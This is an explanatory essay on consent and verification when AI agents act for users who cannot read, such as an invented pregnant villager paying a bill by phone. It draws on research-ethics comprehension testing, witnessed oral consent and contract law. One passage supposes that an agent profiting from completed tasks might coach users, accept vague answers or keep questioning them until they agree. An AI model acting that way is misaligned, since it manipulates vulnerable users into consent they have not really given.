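# Consent and verification for AI agents serving users who cannot read their outputs

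## Who cannot read an agent's output, and what consent and checking involve

An AI agent is a computer system that takes actions for a person, such as submitting a form or making a payment, as well as answering questions. It usually asks the person's permission before an important action and afterwards reports what happened. The request is normally text on a screen with a button to press, and the report is normally a written message or receipt. Someone who cannot read the request can still press the button, but her permission may then mean very little, and she has no obvious way to find out whether the agent did what she wanted.

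### Three groups of people

The most obvious group is adults with little or no literacy. The international bar for literacy is low. Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2*, written for the statistics institute of UNESCO, the UN's education agency, defines literacy as being able to read and write, with understanding, "a short, simple sentence about one's everyday life". In 2024, 739 million young people and adults fell below that bar, two-thirds of them women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA). The figure comes from UNESCO and is still current; RRI's *International Literacy Day 2026* (2026) and UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) both use it. The world adult literacy rate rose only from 86% in 2015 to 88% in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).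 In sub-Saharan Africa the rate is 69%.

Many people who count as literate under UNESCO's definition still cannot use a written confirmation. *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries* (Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager, 2026) reports that 57 million American adults, or 28%, are functionally illiterate, up from 18% a little over a decade ago. Most of them can read a short sentence but struggle with tasks like working through the information on a form. Reading a payment screen with a fee, a date and a cancellation clause is that kind of task.

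Blind and low-vision people are a different case. In *Trends in prevalence of blindness and distance and near vision impairment*, Bourne, Steinmetz and colleagues (2020) estimated that 43.3 million people were blind in 2020, another 295 million had moderate or severe vision impairment, and a further 510 million could not see close print properly because they lacked reading glasses. The International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness still uses these estimates in its atlas.

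Many blind people are excellent readers. Some read braille, and others use a screen reader, a program that speaks the text on a screen or sends it to a braille display. In WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026), 60% of the respondents with disabilities called themselves advanced screen reader users, and about 41% of all respondents said they commonly use AI for guidance in online tasks. The 1,780 respondents are not a representative sample, and are unlikely to include a blind farmer who never went to school. But a skilled screen reader user mostly needs an agent's output to be in a form her software can handle, and doesn't need it explained more simply than anyone else does.

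The third group consists of people who do not know the language of the output. A single headcount would mean little, because who belongs to the group depends on the output as much as on the person. A Syrian pharmacist in Germany may read Arabic better than most people but not understand a German payment notice. An accurate written translation that she can keep solves her problem.

Translation helps much less when people read no language well. ThePrint's *‘Mujhe EMI bharna hai’* ("I want to pay my loan instalment"), an Indian news feature, reports that Ujjivan Small Finance Bank had assumed an app with text in regional languages would work for its customers, most of them informal workers. After going back to the field and asking people how they used their phones, the bank built an app around icons and speech. One man told the reporter that he could not follow his other bank's app even in Hindi.

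The groups overlap, so adding up their numbers would count some people twice. Braille, screen readers and written translations all fail someone who is blind, unschooled and far from home.

### From a spoken request to a finished action

Meena, an invented but ordinary user, lives in a village in Maharashtra, India, is five months pregnant and cannot read. She calls a phone agent and asks it to enrol her in a maternal health programme and pay the household's electricity bill.

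The enrolment half of her request resembles an existing system. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a Hindi voice agent, now in a pilot, that enrols mothers by phone, and cites survey figures showing that more than half the women in India's poorest fifth cannot read at all. The payment half is also plausible. ThePrint describes an Indian service that lets people send money by ringing a number and speaking, and in 2024 an executive at HDFC, a large Indian bank, talked about paying electricity bills by voice.

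In a system like the one Dalmia and colleagues built, software detects when Meena has stopped talking, and a speech recognition model turns the audio into text. A language model picks out the values the form needs, such as her name, her district and how many months pregnant she is. Fixed rules then check those values (a phone number must have ten digits, for instance) and choose the next question. A second language model words the question, and a speech synthesiser says it aloud. The form in the pilot has twelve fields, the last of which is for the final four digits of the caller's Aadhaar number, India's national ID. Some questions depend on earlier answers. If Meena says she is pregnant, the agent asks how far along she is, and if not, it asks about her baby.

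To pay the bill, the agent has to identify the electricity company, find Meena's customer number and the amount due, choose an account to draw on, and send the payment instruction. It might do this through a direct connection to a payment system or by operating a website as a person would. According to OpenAI, its ChatGPT agent works the second way, using screenshots of a browser window to click buttons and fill in forms.

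Meena hears very little of this. She takes part in the call only by speaking and listening, but the transcript, the extracted values and the finished form are all text. If the agent records the wrong district, she cannot read the record to catch the mistake. She will learn of it only if the agent says the district aloud or something later goes wrong.

Users who can read rely on text most when they give an agent permission and when they check its work. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, the agent requests permission before "actions of consequence", and the user can interrupt it or take over the browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page, also describes a "watch mode" for certain sites, in which the user has to supervise the agent as it works. The conversation history keeps the chat, the agent's browsing history and its screenshots until the user deletes them, so a user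 who doubts the result can check them. These safeguards are sensible for someone who can see and read a screen, but they don't help Meena, because she would have to watch the browser to supervise the agent and read a screenshot of a receipt to check a purchase.

Even services designed for speech tend to keep a little text. In the Indian phone payment service, the only text-based step is entering the PIN, which shows that the caller knows the PIN but not that she knew where the money was going.

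### Consent comes before the act, verification after it

Writers on medical and research ethics usually break consent into four elements: disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and authorisation. Disclosure means that someone tells Meena what the act involves. For the enrolment, that includes who will receive her details and what calls or visits will follow. For the bill, it includes how much money will leave which account. Understanding means that she takes this in well enough to know what she is agreeing to. How much understanding is enough is probably the most contested question in the subject. Voluntariness means that she is free to refuse. Even with a perfect explanation, she may not be, because she may believe that the clinic will turn her away unless she enrols, or her husband may own the phone and be listening. Authorisation means that she says yes and intends it as permission to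 go ahead.

That last element is easy to miss on a phone call, because the user says yes to many questions while the agent fills in a form. When Meena says yes to "Are you pregnant?", she is answering the question, not agreeing that anyone may store the answer or pass it on. An agent that submits the form simply because every field has a value has skipped disclosure and authorisation, even if she answered willingly.

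None of the four elements requires reading. An adult who cannot read is as able to weigh a decision as anyone else. Institutions usually deliver the disclosure and record the authorisation in writing because it is convenient for them, but a signature on a page that the signer could not read serves only as a record.

Consent here means a voluntary agreement to a particular act by someone who has been told what it involves. This definition leaves open how well they must understand it. Verification means finding out whether the agent did what the user agreed to. Either can fail without the other. Meena might understand the payment and agree to it, but the agent might then pay a stranger's bill because one digit of the customer number was wrong. A better explanation would not have caught that mistake. Or the agent might correctly enrol her in a programme that she thought was a one-off check-up,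 and an accurate receipt would not excuse that.

Consent and verification are easy to confuse in everyday language. In the payment service that ThePrint describes, the caller gives the recipient's phone number and the amount, and the bank then calls back "to confirm the transaction". The bank could be asking whether to go ahead, which is a request for consent, or reporting that the money has gone, which is a means of verification. A caller who mistakes the question for a report might hang up, wrongly believing that she has paid.

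Meena's two tasks also differ in how easily she can notice a failure. She will eventually find out if the electricity payment fails, perhaps when the company cuts off the supply. If the enrolment fails, she will get no calls, but for some weeks she won't be able to tell this apart from a programme that hasn't started yet. Mistakes in both tasks are hard to reverse, since money sent to the wrong payee may not come back and health information can't be made private again once someone has learned it.

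### Why reading everything aloud is not enough

The natural remedy is for the agent to speak its confirmations and receipts. This is clearly better than text for Meena, though it is a weaker substitute for reading than it seems.

A user who can see the payee, amount, fee and date together on a screen can look back at any of them, but a listener hears them one at a time and may have forgotten the payee and the amount by the time she hears the fee. Shah et al. (2025), in *Design and evaluation of an e-governance ICT solution*, review two decades of design work for non-literate users. Much of the advice they collect is meant to ease this burden on memory, through simple prompts at each step, a way to repeat or slow down the speech, and a sound in response to every action. They also point out that mistakes are hard to correct, because a user who picks the wrong option may not be able to read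 the word "undo" and few existing systems provide a good alternative.

Once the call ends, Meena has no record of it, so she cannot check the amount the next morning or show the confirmation to her sister. A recording would help, but to find one number in six minutes of audio, she would have to listen until it came up.

Screen readers often produce speech too, but users can move around in it, so sound itself is not the obstacle. In the WebAIM survey, 68% of respondents said they start looking for information on a long web page by jumping from heading to heading, and a phone call has no headings. Even skilled users have similar trouble with documents that lack this structure. In the same survey, 86% said PDF files were likely to cause them significant problems, and companies often issue bills and receipts as PDFs.

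When the agent tells Meena that it has paid the bill, she is relying on the same system whose work she wants to check. If the agent has mistaken an error page for a receipt, it will still report success. Literate users face the same problem when they rely on the agent's summary, but they can open the bank's website and look. A blind user can often do this with a screen reader, although the blind and low-vision people interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026) often could not verify what an AI tool had told them. Meena needs either an independent channel, which is a source of information that does not pass through the agent, such as a spoken payment alert from her bank, or a helper who reads for her, such as a relative, health worker or shopkeeper.

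A caller's voice also reveals information about her, such as her gender. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, played recordings of women and men saying the same words to eight models that process audio directly, and had the models choose between descriptions such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". In the most biased model, a male voice raised the odds of the male-stereotyped occupation by a factor of about 1.9. When that model received the words as text with a gendered name attached, the factor was about 1.3. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias. The experiment tested only how models label speakers, so it does not establish that women get worse explanations of a payment, and a system that transcribes speech first discards most of the vocal cues. But if an agent did explain less to callers who sounded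 poor or old, a caller on the phone would have no other explanation to compare with her own.

### Four views

People who have considered how someone can consent without reading, mostly in fields older than AI agents, disagree about what is required. One view, from research ethics, is that the agent must test Meena's understanding before it acts, for example by asking her to explain the payment in her own words. A second, with roots in law, is that her spoken agreement is enough if someone independent of the party seeking it attends the explanation and attests to it. A third, supported by accessibility research, is that the agent should stop at each real choice, such as which account to pay from, and let her make it. A fourth, from payments, is that Meena sets limits in advance, such as a spending cap or a fixed payee, perhaps with help from someone she trusts, and the agent acts within them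 without asking again.

A designer can combine these. The enrolment happens once and involves sharing health information, so a witness or a test of understanding may be worth the trouble. The electricity bill recurs, so Meena might reasonably prefer to set a cap once and hear from the agent only when a bill exceeds it.

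## The view that an agent must test understanding before it acts

The phone agent tells Meena it is about to send 1,240 rupees from her savings account to the electricity company, and asks whether to go ahead. She says yes. She believes the money will leave at the end of the month, after her husband's wages arrive, and that she can cancel until then. But it will leave at once, and she won't be able to get it back.

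On the research ethics view, Meena has not given permission for this payment, because she agreed to one she could cancel and this one is final. She says yes just as someone who understood would, so the agent has to find out what she thinks she is agreeing to before it sends anything.

### Agreeing and authorising

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, gave this argument its best-known philosophical basis. Their chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* distinguishes agreeing to something from authorising it. A child who submits to a school principal's punishment goes along with it without authorising it, and patients often go along with doctors in the same way. Someone who authorises an act uses her own right to decide, gives another person the power to carry out the decision, and takes on some responsibility for what follows.

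On this account, a patient gives informed consent when she intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control. Meena has to understand both that she is authorising something and what she is authorising. She would not understand the first if she took "Shall I go ahead?" to mean "Shall I go on talking?" Her mistake about the payment concerns the second.

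Faden and Beauchamp require a person to understand "substantially" but not fully, and they think many ordinary patients meet this standard. In *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent*, Beauchamp (2017) says a person must understand the material information and the recommended plan, so Meena doesn't need to know how banks settle payments.

Faden and Beauchamp do not think consent always requires an explanation. A physician who is about to have an operation as a patient may already know everything relevant. If what matters is understanding, an explanation is only one way to achieve it, and a test can sometimes replace the explanation. If Meena pays the same bill by phone every month, the agent could ask her what will happen to the money and skip the explanation when she answers correctly.

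Faden and Beauchamp wrote about medicine and research, not AI. They considered whether "informed consent" might also cover withdrawing money from a bank account or "hiring an agent", evidently meaning a human one. They accepted that the concept could extend that far but kept the term for medicine and research, where it had developed. They also asked whether medical procedures with minimal risk should have consent requirements at all. Anyone who wants AI agents to test their users is therefore using their account of what authorising is, and has to argue separately that a given payment is serious enough to need a test.

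### How little a yes shows

The main codes of research ethics expect researchers to check. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, quote several of them. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code, has the physician seek consent only "after ensuring that the potential subject has understood the information". The Belmont Report, an American statement of principles from 1978, makes investigators "responsible for ascertaining" that the person has understood. (Millum and Bromwich themselves argue that consent can be valid without understanding of everything the researcher ought to disclose.)

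Asking "Do you understand?" is a poor test of understanding. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, warns clinicians that patients are likely to answer yes whether or not they understand. According to its training slides, *Teach-back*, patients may do so because they feel embarrassed or intimidated, or because they mistakenly think they have understood.

*Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures* (MacQueen, Chen and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in Tanzania in which staff read 80 women a consent form of about 4,700 words for an invented trial of a daily pill to prevent HIV. Half the women then answered open questions covering 39 points, and on average they mentioned about 24. When the interviewer read the 39 points back and asked how easy each had been to understand, the same women rated about 33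 of them easy. Forgetting probably explains some of the gap, since it is easier to rate a statement one has just heard than to recall it unprompted. Still, an agent that asks "Is that clear?" is relying on the same kind of self-rating, which can overstate how much the user understood.

### A pass mark in Haiti

*Comprehension during informed consent in a less-developed country* (Fitzgerald, Marotte and colleagues, 2002) describes a study of HIV transmission in Haiti. People had to score at least 12 out of 15 on an oral examination about the consent form before they could enrol. Of the 15 people who received the information in a single meeting with a physician, three passed.

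People did much better after a fuller explanation. Mantell (2002), in a news report on the study, writes that 80% passed after a Haitian social worker had explained the research in more depth, using visual props. The group that met only the physician was tiny, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. But twelve people had heard a doctor's explanation and still could not answer enough questions about it. Without the examination, they would have been asked to sign the form anyway. The researchers concluded that testing should be routine in trials in developing countries. According to MacQueen and colleagues, HIV prevention trials typically ask people to sign only after they have demonstrated adequate comprehension.

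### Quizzes, teach-back and trying again

In a true-or-false quiz, a staff member reads a statement aloud, such as "Everyone receives a drug in the pill", and the participant says whether it is true. Every participant gets the same questions, and anyone with the answer key can mark the answers. A phone agent could give the quiz by having participants press one key for true and another for false.

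Someone who understands nothing will guess the answers to three true-or-false questions correctly one time in eight. Asking the same question again tests nothing, because once the agent has told Meena that "true" was wrong, she knows the answer is "false". The format can also lead people who do understand to answer wrongly. *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials* (2012) points out that these tests can be difficult for volunteers with little education or no experience of being tested. Meena may have this difficulty because she never went to school, where people practise judging deliberately false statements.

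In teach-back, as AHRQ describes it, the clinician explains one small piece, then asks the patient to say it back in her own words. A patient who repeats the clinician's words may not have understood them. The question has to put the burden on the explainer, as in "I want to make sure I explained things clearly". If the answer contains a mistake, the clinician explains the point in a different way and asks again, until the patient can describe it correctly. The *Teach Back Guide* (2025) suggests responding to a wrong answer with "I must not have done a good job explaining. Let me try again."

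AHRQ says that teach-back tests the explanation, not the patient. It isn't a memory test, so patients may look at a handout as long as they don't just read it aloud. Meena has no handout she could use, so the agent would have to repeat any fact whenever she asks.

A low score on the Haitian examination kept a person out of the study, but nobody fails a teach-back, at least in AHRQ's version. An agent that refuses to pay until Meena explains the payment correctly would be using teach-back as a test she must pass, like the Haitian examination.

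### Why open questions test more

The Tanzanian researchers randomly assigned women to answer open or true-or-false questions about the same facts. To check whether women knew they could leave the trial, the researchers gave one group the false statement that they could leave only after finishing all the activities, and asked the other group, "When can a woman leave the study?" The open question required women to come up with an answer themselves instead of accepting or rejecting one.

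Women who answered true-or-false questions scored an average of 32.4 out of 39, while those who answered open questions averaged 23.8. Guessing could explain much of the difference. If a woman knows *k* answers and guesses the others at even odds, her expected score is *k* + (39 − *k*)/2. A score of 32.4 then corresponds to knowing about 26 answers, which is not far above 23.8. This calculation is rough because it assumes that nobody holds a firm but mistaken belief.

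Open questions also introduce bias. One question about the benefits of the trial covered eight points, and women mentioned fewer than four on average, perhaps because they stopped before listing everything they knew. MacQueen and colleagues add that cultural or gender norms may make women reticent. Only three of the 80 women could not read a simple sentence, and all three were in the true-or-false group, so the comparison provides little direct evidence about people like Meena. An agent can at least avoid the problem of incomplete lists by asking about one fact at a time.

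Open answers also make misunderstandings easier to correct. If Meena says that the money will go "when the wages come", her answer shows what the agent needs to explain, whereas answering "true" to a false statement shows only that something is wrong.

A designer can use more than one kind of question. *Training trial staff in the use of a mixed method assessment* (2012) describes a tool for HIV vaccine trials with true-or-false questions for simple ideas and open-ended scenarios for complex ones. A scenario for Meena would be "Your sister rings tonight to say that she has already paid this bill. What can you do?"

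### A spoken test in the Gambia

Having an interviewer read questions aloud was not enough to test participants in the Gambia who could not read, because Mandinka, Wolof and Fula have no standard written form. Interviewers working from an English sheet would have had to translate as they went, so two participants could have heard two different questions.

Researchers there instead had native speakers translate the questions into the three languages and record them. Other native speakers translated the recordings back into English so that the team could compare them with the original. A laptop played each question, and participants answered aloud or pointed to a symbol on the screen, such as a star or a fish, that stood for their choice. They learned the format from practice questions about things everyone knew, such as whether *domoda* soup is made from bread, groundnuts, yams or oranges.

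*A multimedia consent tool for research participants in the Gambia* divides the final version's 26 questions into nine open, seven closed and ten multiple-choice, and treats the open ones as measuring understanding and the rest as measuring recall. The questions cover topics including the right to withdraw, the risks, confidentiality and the use of a placebo. *Multimedia Informed Consent Tool for a Low Literacy African Research Population* (Afolabi, Bojang and colleagues, 2014) reports that a fully correct open answer earns five points, a correct closed answer three, "I don't know" one, and a wrong answer none. Scoring "I don't know" above a wrong answer is a good rule for an agent to copy.

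To validate the questionnaire, the team tested a 34-question draft on 250 people enrolled in two trials, one urban and one rural. They dropped eight questions that fitted poorly with the rest statistically, but kept five other weak ones because their topics, such as the right to withdraw, were too basic to leave out. About half the participants took the test again a week later, and their two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement. Scores correlated much less with those from an existing consent questionnaire, at 0.31.

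People with schooling scored higher than people without it, and the team counted this as further evidence that the test worked. But the same gap would appear if the questionnaire partly measured how used people were to answering questions. There was also no accepted measure of understanding to compare the scores with. The validation shows that a spoken test can give consistent results in languages without a standard written form, but it is less convincing evidence that the people who scored well were the ones who understood. A later study, *An adapted instrument to assess informed consent comprehension among youth and parents*, adapted the questionnaire for rural western Kenya.

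The questions took an average of 32 minutes in Afolabi and colleagues' pilot. That may be reasonable before a malaria drug trial, but it is too long for paying an electricity bill. An agent could use the same fixed recordings and back-translation but ask far fewer questions.

### What the agent would ask Meena

Three facts about the bill payment plausibly matter enough to test. If Meena is wrong about any of them, she may approve a payment she would otherwise have refused, and she may not be able to repair the damage.

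| Fact she must understand | What counts as understanding | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | She gives the figure and can say whether it is more than usual | The agent repeats it slowly, compares it with last month's bill and asks again |
| Payee | She says that the electricity company gets the money | The agent checks whether it has the wrong bill before explaining again |
| Whether it can be undone | She knows that she must change her mind before the money goes | The agent explains in different words and asks a new question |

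The agent might begin, "I am ready to pay your electricity bill. It is 1,240 rupees, and the money goes to the electricity company. I want to check that I said that clearly. Who gets the money, and how much?" Meena answers, "The electricity people. Twelve hundred and forty." She is right, but she could just be repeating what she heard, since there are few other ways to say a name and a number. So the agent asks whether that is more than she usually pays. She says, "A bit more. It's been hot."

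The agent turns to the third fact. "Once I send the money, we can't get it back. Suppose your sister rings tonight and says she has already paid this bill. What could you do?" Meena says, "I'd ring you and you'd stop it."

The agent does not pay. It says, "I didn't explain that well. Sending the money is like dropping it into a locked box. After that, neither of us can take it out. So if you wanted to change your mind, when would you have to tell me?" Meena says, "Before you send it." The agent asks for permission only after this answer, saying, "That's right. Do you want me to send 1,240 rupees to the electricity company now, or leave it?"

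The agent asks for permission last, separately from the test, because Meena may understand the payment perfectly and still decide to ask her sister first. AHRQ's sample questions for medical consent also include one about what might happen if the patient chose no treatment. The agent could ask Meena what she thinks will happen if she waits a week to pay the bill, and her answer might reveal that she feels she has no choice.

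If she still gets the third question wrong after a couple of explanations, the agent should leave the bill unpaid and offer to bring in a person. If it kept retrying, she would eventually learn the right words without understanding them. Stopping can also do harm, since a rule that protects one user from a mistake may leave another without electricity.

The enrolment would need other questions: who will receive her health details, what calls will follow, and whether the clinic will still see her if she refuses.

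### Systems that already check understanding

*Consent Understanding and Verification for Personalized Assistive Systems* (Jaggi, Carli and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published design. It adds a consent module to EREBOTS, a framework for building virtual assistants, with healthcare in mind. The module divides the consent form into sections, each with a short explanation and examples, and the user accepts or rejects each one. A rejection ends the process. The module also asks true-or-false questions, questions answered with a number, such as a time period, and open questions. After a wrong answer, the user has to review the material and try again. The module asks more questions while the user is using the assistant, and the user can withdraw or change consent after discovering a misunderstanding.

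The later questions are useful for long-running permissions, because Meena might understand in June who receives her health details and forget by October. But Jaggi and colleagues designed the module for consent to data use, not payments, and they had not yet tried it on users. They also suggest text layout and visual cues to aid clarity, but neither can be used in a phone call.

In the Brain Health Registry's *VICA* (Voice Agent Informed Consent Assistant) study, which was recruiting in 2026, volunteers phone an AI assistant that reads them a sample consent form, answers their questions and checks their understanding. The aim is to learn whether people find this easy to use and helpful. The volunteers are adults aged 55 and over who already belong to the registry, and they give their real consent and fill in questionnaires online. Even a very good result would therefore not show how well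 the assistant works for people who cannot use a written web page, or for decisions that have consequences.

Some work on AI in places with low literacy proposes informing people but not testing their understanding. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes that patients be told, perhaps by a health worker, that a computer system analysed their data, in their own language and at their literacy level. A supporter of testing would also want patients to be asked what they understood.

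### Who sets the test and who marks it

An agent that explains the payment, writes the questions and judges the answers has a conflict of interest if the company behind it profits from completed tasks. It could hint at the answer, accept a vague one, or keep questioning Meena until she says whatever will end the call. Jaggi and colleagues have a similar worry, that repeated rounds of explanation and questioning could push people into accepting terms they don't fully understand. They propose keeping a record of what the system told the user and how it did so.

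Supporters of testing can reply that the agent need not write or mark the test itself. In the EREBOTS design, experts validate the file of questions beforehand. A bank regulator or a consumer organisation could likewise write the questions for payments, record them in Marathi, and set the acceptable answers, the pass mark and the number of attempts. The agent would only play the recordings. A different company's system could mark Meena's answers, and people could listen to a sample of the calls.

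This mostly works for closed questions. Open answers need judgement, and no answer key can cover everything a caller might say about a locked box. The questions that reveal most about understanding are therefore the hardest to assess without relying on the agent. An agent that knows the questions can also use its explanation to coach Meena to answer only those. Varying the scenarios would make coaching harder.

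Someone also has to choose the pass mark, and researchers have not agreed on how. The women who answered open questions in Tanzania covered 61% of the points on average, and MacQueen and colleagues ask whether that would be acceptable but do not answer. Millum and Bromwich describe a study in which an expert panel agreed on what people must understand before giving samples to a biobank. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants still did not understand all of it after review and retesting. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had not understood them.

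Faden and Beauchamp offer a way to compare consent rules without a perfect pass mark. Other things being equal, one set is better than another if it produces more real authorisations, accepts fewer people who have not really authorised anything, and turns away fewer who have. A strict test of Meena's understanding does well on the second criterion and may do badly on the third, particularly if she understands the payment but freezes when a machine questions her. Faden and Beauchamp add that rule-makers must weigh the burden on institutions and the effect on people's welfare. Three questions seem a small burden for a first payment to an unfamiliar payee, but they are harder to justify for the same bill every month.

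## The view that a witnessed spoken agreement is enough

Educated people who can read their consent forms also do badly on tests of understanding. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey in which 29% of American cancer patients in clinical trials wrongly agreed that research had already proved the trial treatment the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. If consent requires understanding points like this, many of the patients never consented, and their doctors treated them without permission.

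Supporters of a second view doubt the requirement because of results like this. They think whoever asks for permission must explain the act clearly, allow questions, and neither deceive nor pressure the other person. If she then says yes, they count that as consent, even if she would fail a quiz. For a person who cannot read, they also require an independent witness who hears the explanation and can say later what happened. They argue that Meena shouldn't have to pass a test, because literate customers don't have to pass one before pressing "Pay".

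### What a comprehension rule would cost

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan made the argument in *The Lancet* in 2003. Bromwich (2014) sets it out before criticizing it in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*. Sreenivasan begins by saying that many volunteers will never adequately understand what researchers have to tell them, so enforcing the requirement that they understand would endanger valuable research, and its justification "had better be pretty impressive".

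In a later version of the argument, *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?* (2007), Sreenivasan says that consent doesn't require comprehension. He argues that the usual view, that it does, treats an ethical aspiration as a minimum standard. He also objects that it makes researchers wholly responsible for whether participants understand, and that it would shut down many studies that are otherwise ethical. In his view, researchers have two duties, to disclose and to obtain voluntary agreement. They explain in the hope that people will understand, but consent can still be valid when people don't.

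The obvious objection is that people need understanding to protect their own interests. Sreenivasan replies that those interests are already protected in trials that an ethics committee has approved, that follow earlier research past the first phase of testing, and whose likely benefits to the participant outweigh the risks. He argues that an adult who volunteers for such a trial after a proper explanation gives valid consent, even if she misjudges the balance of risks and benefits. He also points out that everyone accepts a refusal from someone who has misunderstood, and asks why consent based on a misunderstanding should count for less.

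Bromwich replies that hardly any trials qualify. Even a comparison of two standard treatments usually involves extra scans or blood tests, which carry some risk and don't benefit the patient. She also distinguishes mistaken consent from mistaken refusal, because someone who refuses out of confusion may miss a benefit, but nobody has intruded on her body or property.

Meena's electricity bill fits Sreenivasan's argument better than most drug trials do, provided the bill is genuine and she doesn't need the money for food. But his argument relies on an independent judgement that the act is good for the person. No committee has checked either condition, and the agent's opinion that she ought to pay is no substitute. Bromwich's point about refusals applies here too. If Meena says no by mistake, she can ring back, but a mistaken yes sends the money.

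### Consent as a waiver

Manson and O'Neill give a different defence of thinner consent in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (2007). They treat consent as a way of setting aside particular rights and prohibitions "in controlled and specific ways" while leaving the others in place. A surgeon may not normally cut anyone, but a patient's consent lifts that prohibition for one surgeon and one operation. They argue that consent can never be fully specific or explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always better.

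Normally nobody may take money from Meena's account. When she agrees to the payment, she lifts that prohibition for one agent, one payee and 1,240 rupees. The agent still may not pay 1,420, settle next month's bill or sell her phone number, and she doesn't need to anticipate and forbid these things. The explanation can therefore be fairly short, which suits a phone call. But it can be short only because other rules protect her, and a rule against selling her number does little if nobody enforces it.

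### What Meena must hear and what she must grasp

Millum and Bromwich reject most writers' assumption that people must disclose information because the other person has to understand it. They compare two cases. In the first, a researcher tells a volunteer about two risks of a drug and says there may be others. A third risk exists, but nobody knows about it yet. In the second, the researcher knows about the third risk and doesn't mention it. The volunteer understands the same things in both cases, yet his consent seems valid only in the first, so his understanding can't explain the difference. The second case is different because the researcher steered his decision by hiding that risk.

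On their account, the person asking for consent must disclose any information she has if she has reason to think it relevant and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. She must also put it in a form he can understand. If she explains risks in English to someone she knows speaks only Spanish, she controls what he learns just as she would by saying nothing. An agent would do the same if it sent Meena the terms as a text message, knowing she could not read.

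The other person has to understand much less. He must know that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. He can be wrong about the risks or the purpose and still consent, just as someone can lend a car without knowing why the borrower needs it.

The last item on that list is stricter than it seems. In Millum and Bromwich's example, Yusef agrees to let Shannon kiss him, which permits a kiss now but not a kiss tomorrow or a haircut. Meena believed that the money would leave her account at the end of the month, so by the same reasoning she permitted a payment then, and probably not one made today. Her consent would therefore be incomplete even on this lenient view.

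This view is more forgiving towards the agent. Millum and Bromwich call a doctor "innocently mistaken" if she has no reason to suspect that her patient has misheard her, and they think she may be entitled to go ahead. An agent that clearly told Meena the money would leave at once could claim the same excuse. A supporter of testing would reply that the agent could easily have discovered the misunderstanding by asking her.

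### Reading aloud before a witness

Clinical trials have a standard procedure for participants who cannot read. The current version is in E6(R3), the good clinical practice guideline from ICH, an international council where regulators and drug companies agree on common rules. The guideline took effect in the EU in July 2025, according to The Front Room's *ICH E6(R3) Good Clinical Practice*.

A member of the trial staff reads the consent form and any other written information aloud and explains it. The participant gets ample time to ask questions and decide. She then agrees orally and, if she can, signs and dates the form. ICH's definition of a signature includes a unique mark or symbol, so a thumbprint can count where local rules allow it. The witness and the person who led the discussion then sign and date the form.

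The witness has to be present for the whole discussion, either in the room or remotely. ICH's definition requires someone who is independent of the trial, cannot be unfairly influenced by the people running it, and reads the form and anything else staff read out. The witness can therefore notice if staff skip a paragraph or soften a risk.

By signing, the witness and the staff member each attest that the information was "accurately explained to and apparently understood by" the participant, and that she consented freely. Neither vouches for what she actually understood or for whether joining was a good idea.

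American federal rules offer a "short form" for the same purpose. The researcher explains the study orally, and the participant signs a brief document stating that this happened. An ethics board must first approve a written summary of what the researcher will say. A witness signs both the short form and the summary. The rules don't require the witness to be independent, and official guidance allows an interpreter helping with the conversation to act as the witness. An approved summary would be useful for AI agents too, because someone outside the company would have read the explanation before any caller heard it.

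India's New Drugs and Clinical Trials Rules of 2019 also require an impartial witness for participants who cannot read or write. In trials of new chemical or molecular entities, investigators must make an audio-video recording of the consent process with participants classed as vulnerable, including the explanation and the participant's understanding of it. For HIV and leprosy drugs, the rules require only an audio recording, presumably because a video could identify someone as having a stigmatised disease. India introduced video recording for all trial participants in 2013 and narrowed the requirement two years later.

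### When the person reading aloud gets it wrong

In *Thoroughgood's Case* (1582), a tenant owed rent to a landowner who could not read. A bystander told the landowner that a deed only released the tenant from the unpaid rent. The landowner agreed on that basis and executed the deed, which in fact also gave up his claim to the land. The English court held that the deed did not bind him. Lawyers call this defence *non est factum*, Latin for "it is not my deed".

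Later judges narrowed the defence, because releasing a signer from a document often leaves the loss with someone who relied on it honestly. In *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* (1970), a 78-year-old widow with broken glasses signed what she took to be a gift of her house to her nephew. The document actually transferred the house to his associate, who mortgaged it. The House of Lords held that the document bound her. It ruled that a signer who uses this defence must show that the document was fundamentally different from what they believed it to be, and that they were not careless.

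The defence can still succeed. In *Petelin v Cullen* (1975), a man who could not read English had signed what he thought was a receipt for 50 dollars. The paper extended someone's option to buy his land, and the High Court of Australia held that the document did not bind him.

Meena signs nothing on the phone, so a dispute over her payment would more likely depend on payment law or misrepresentation. But the reasoning in the 1582 case suits a spoken agreement, because the landowner had agreed only to what he heard. Under the later cases, this reasoning gives little protection against smaller errors. If the agent tells Meena the bill is 1,240 rupees and pays 1,290, the payment is not fundamentally different from the one she approved, even though she has lost 50 rupees.

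### Laws for people who hire a writer

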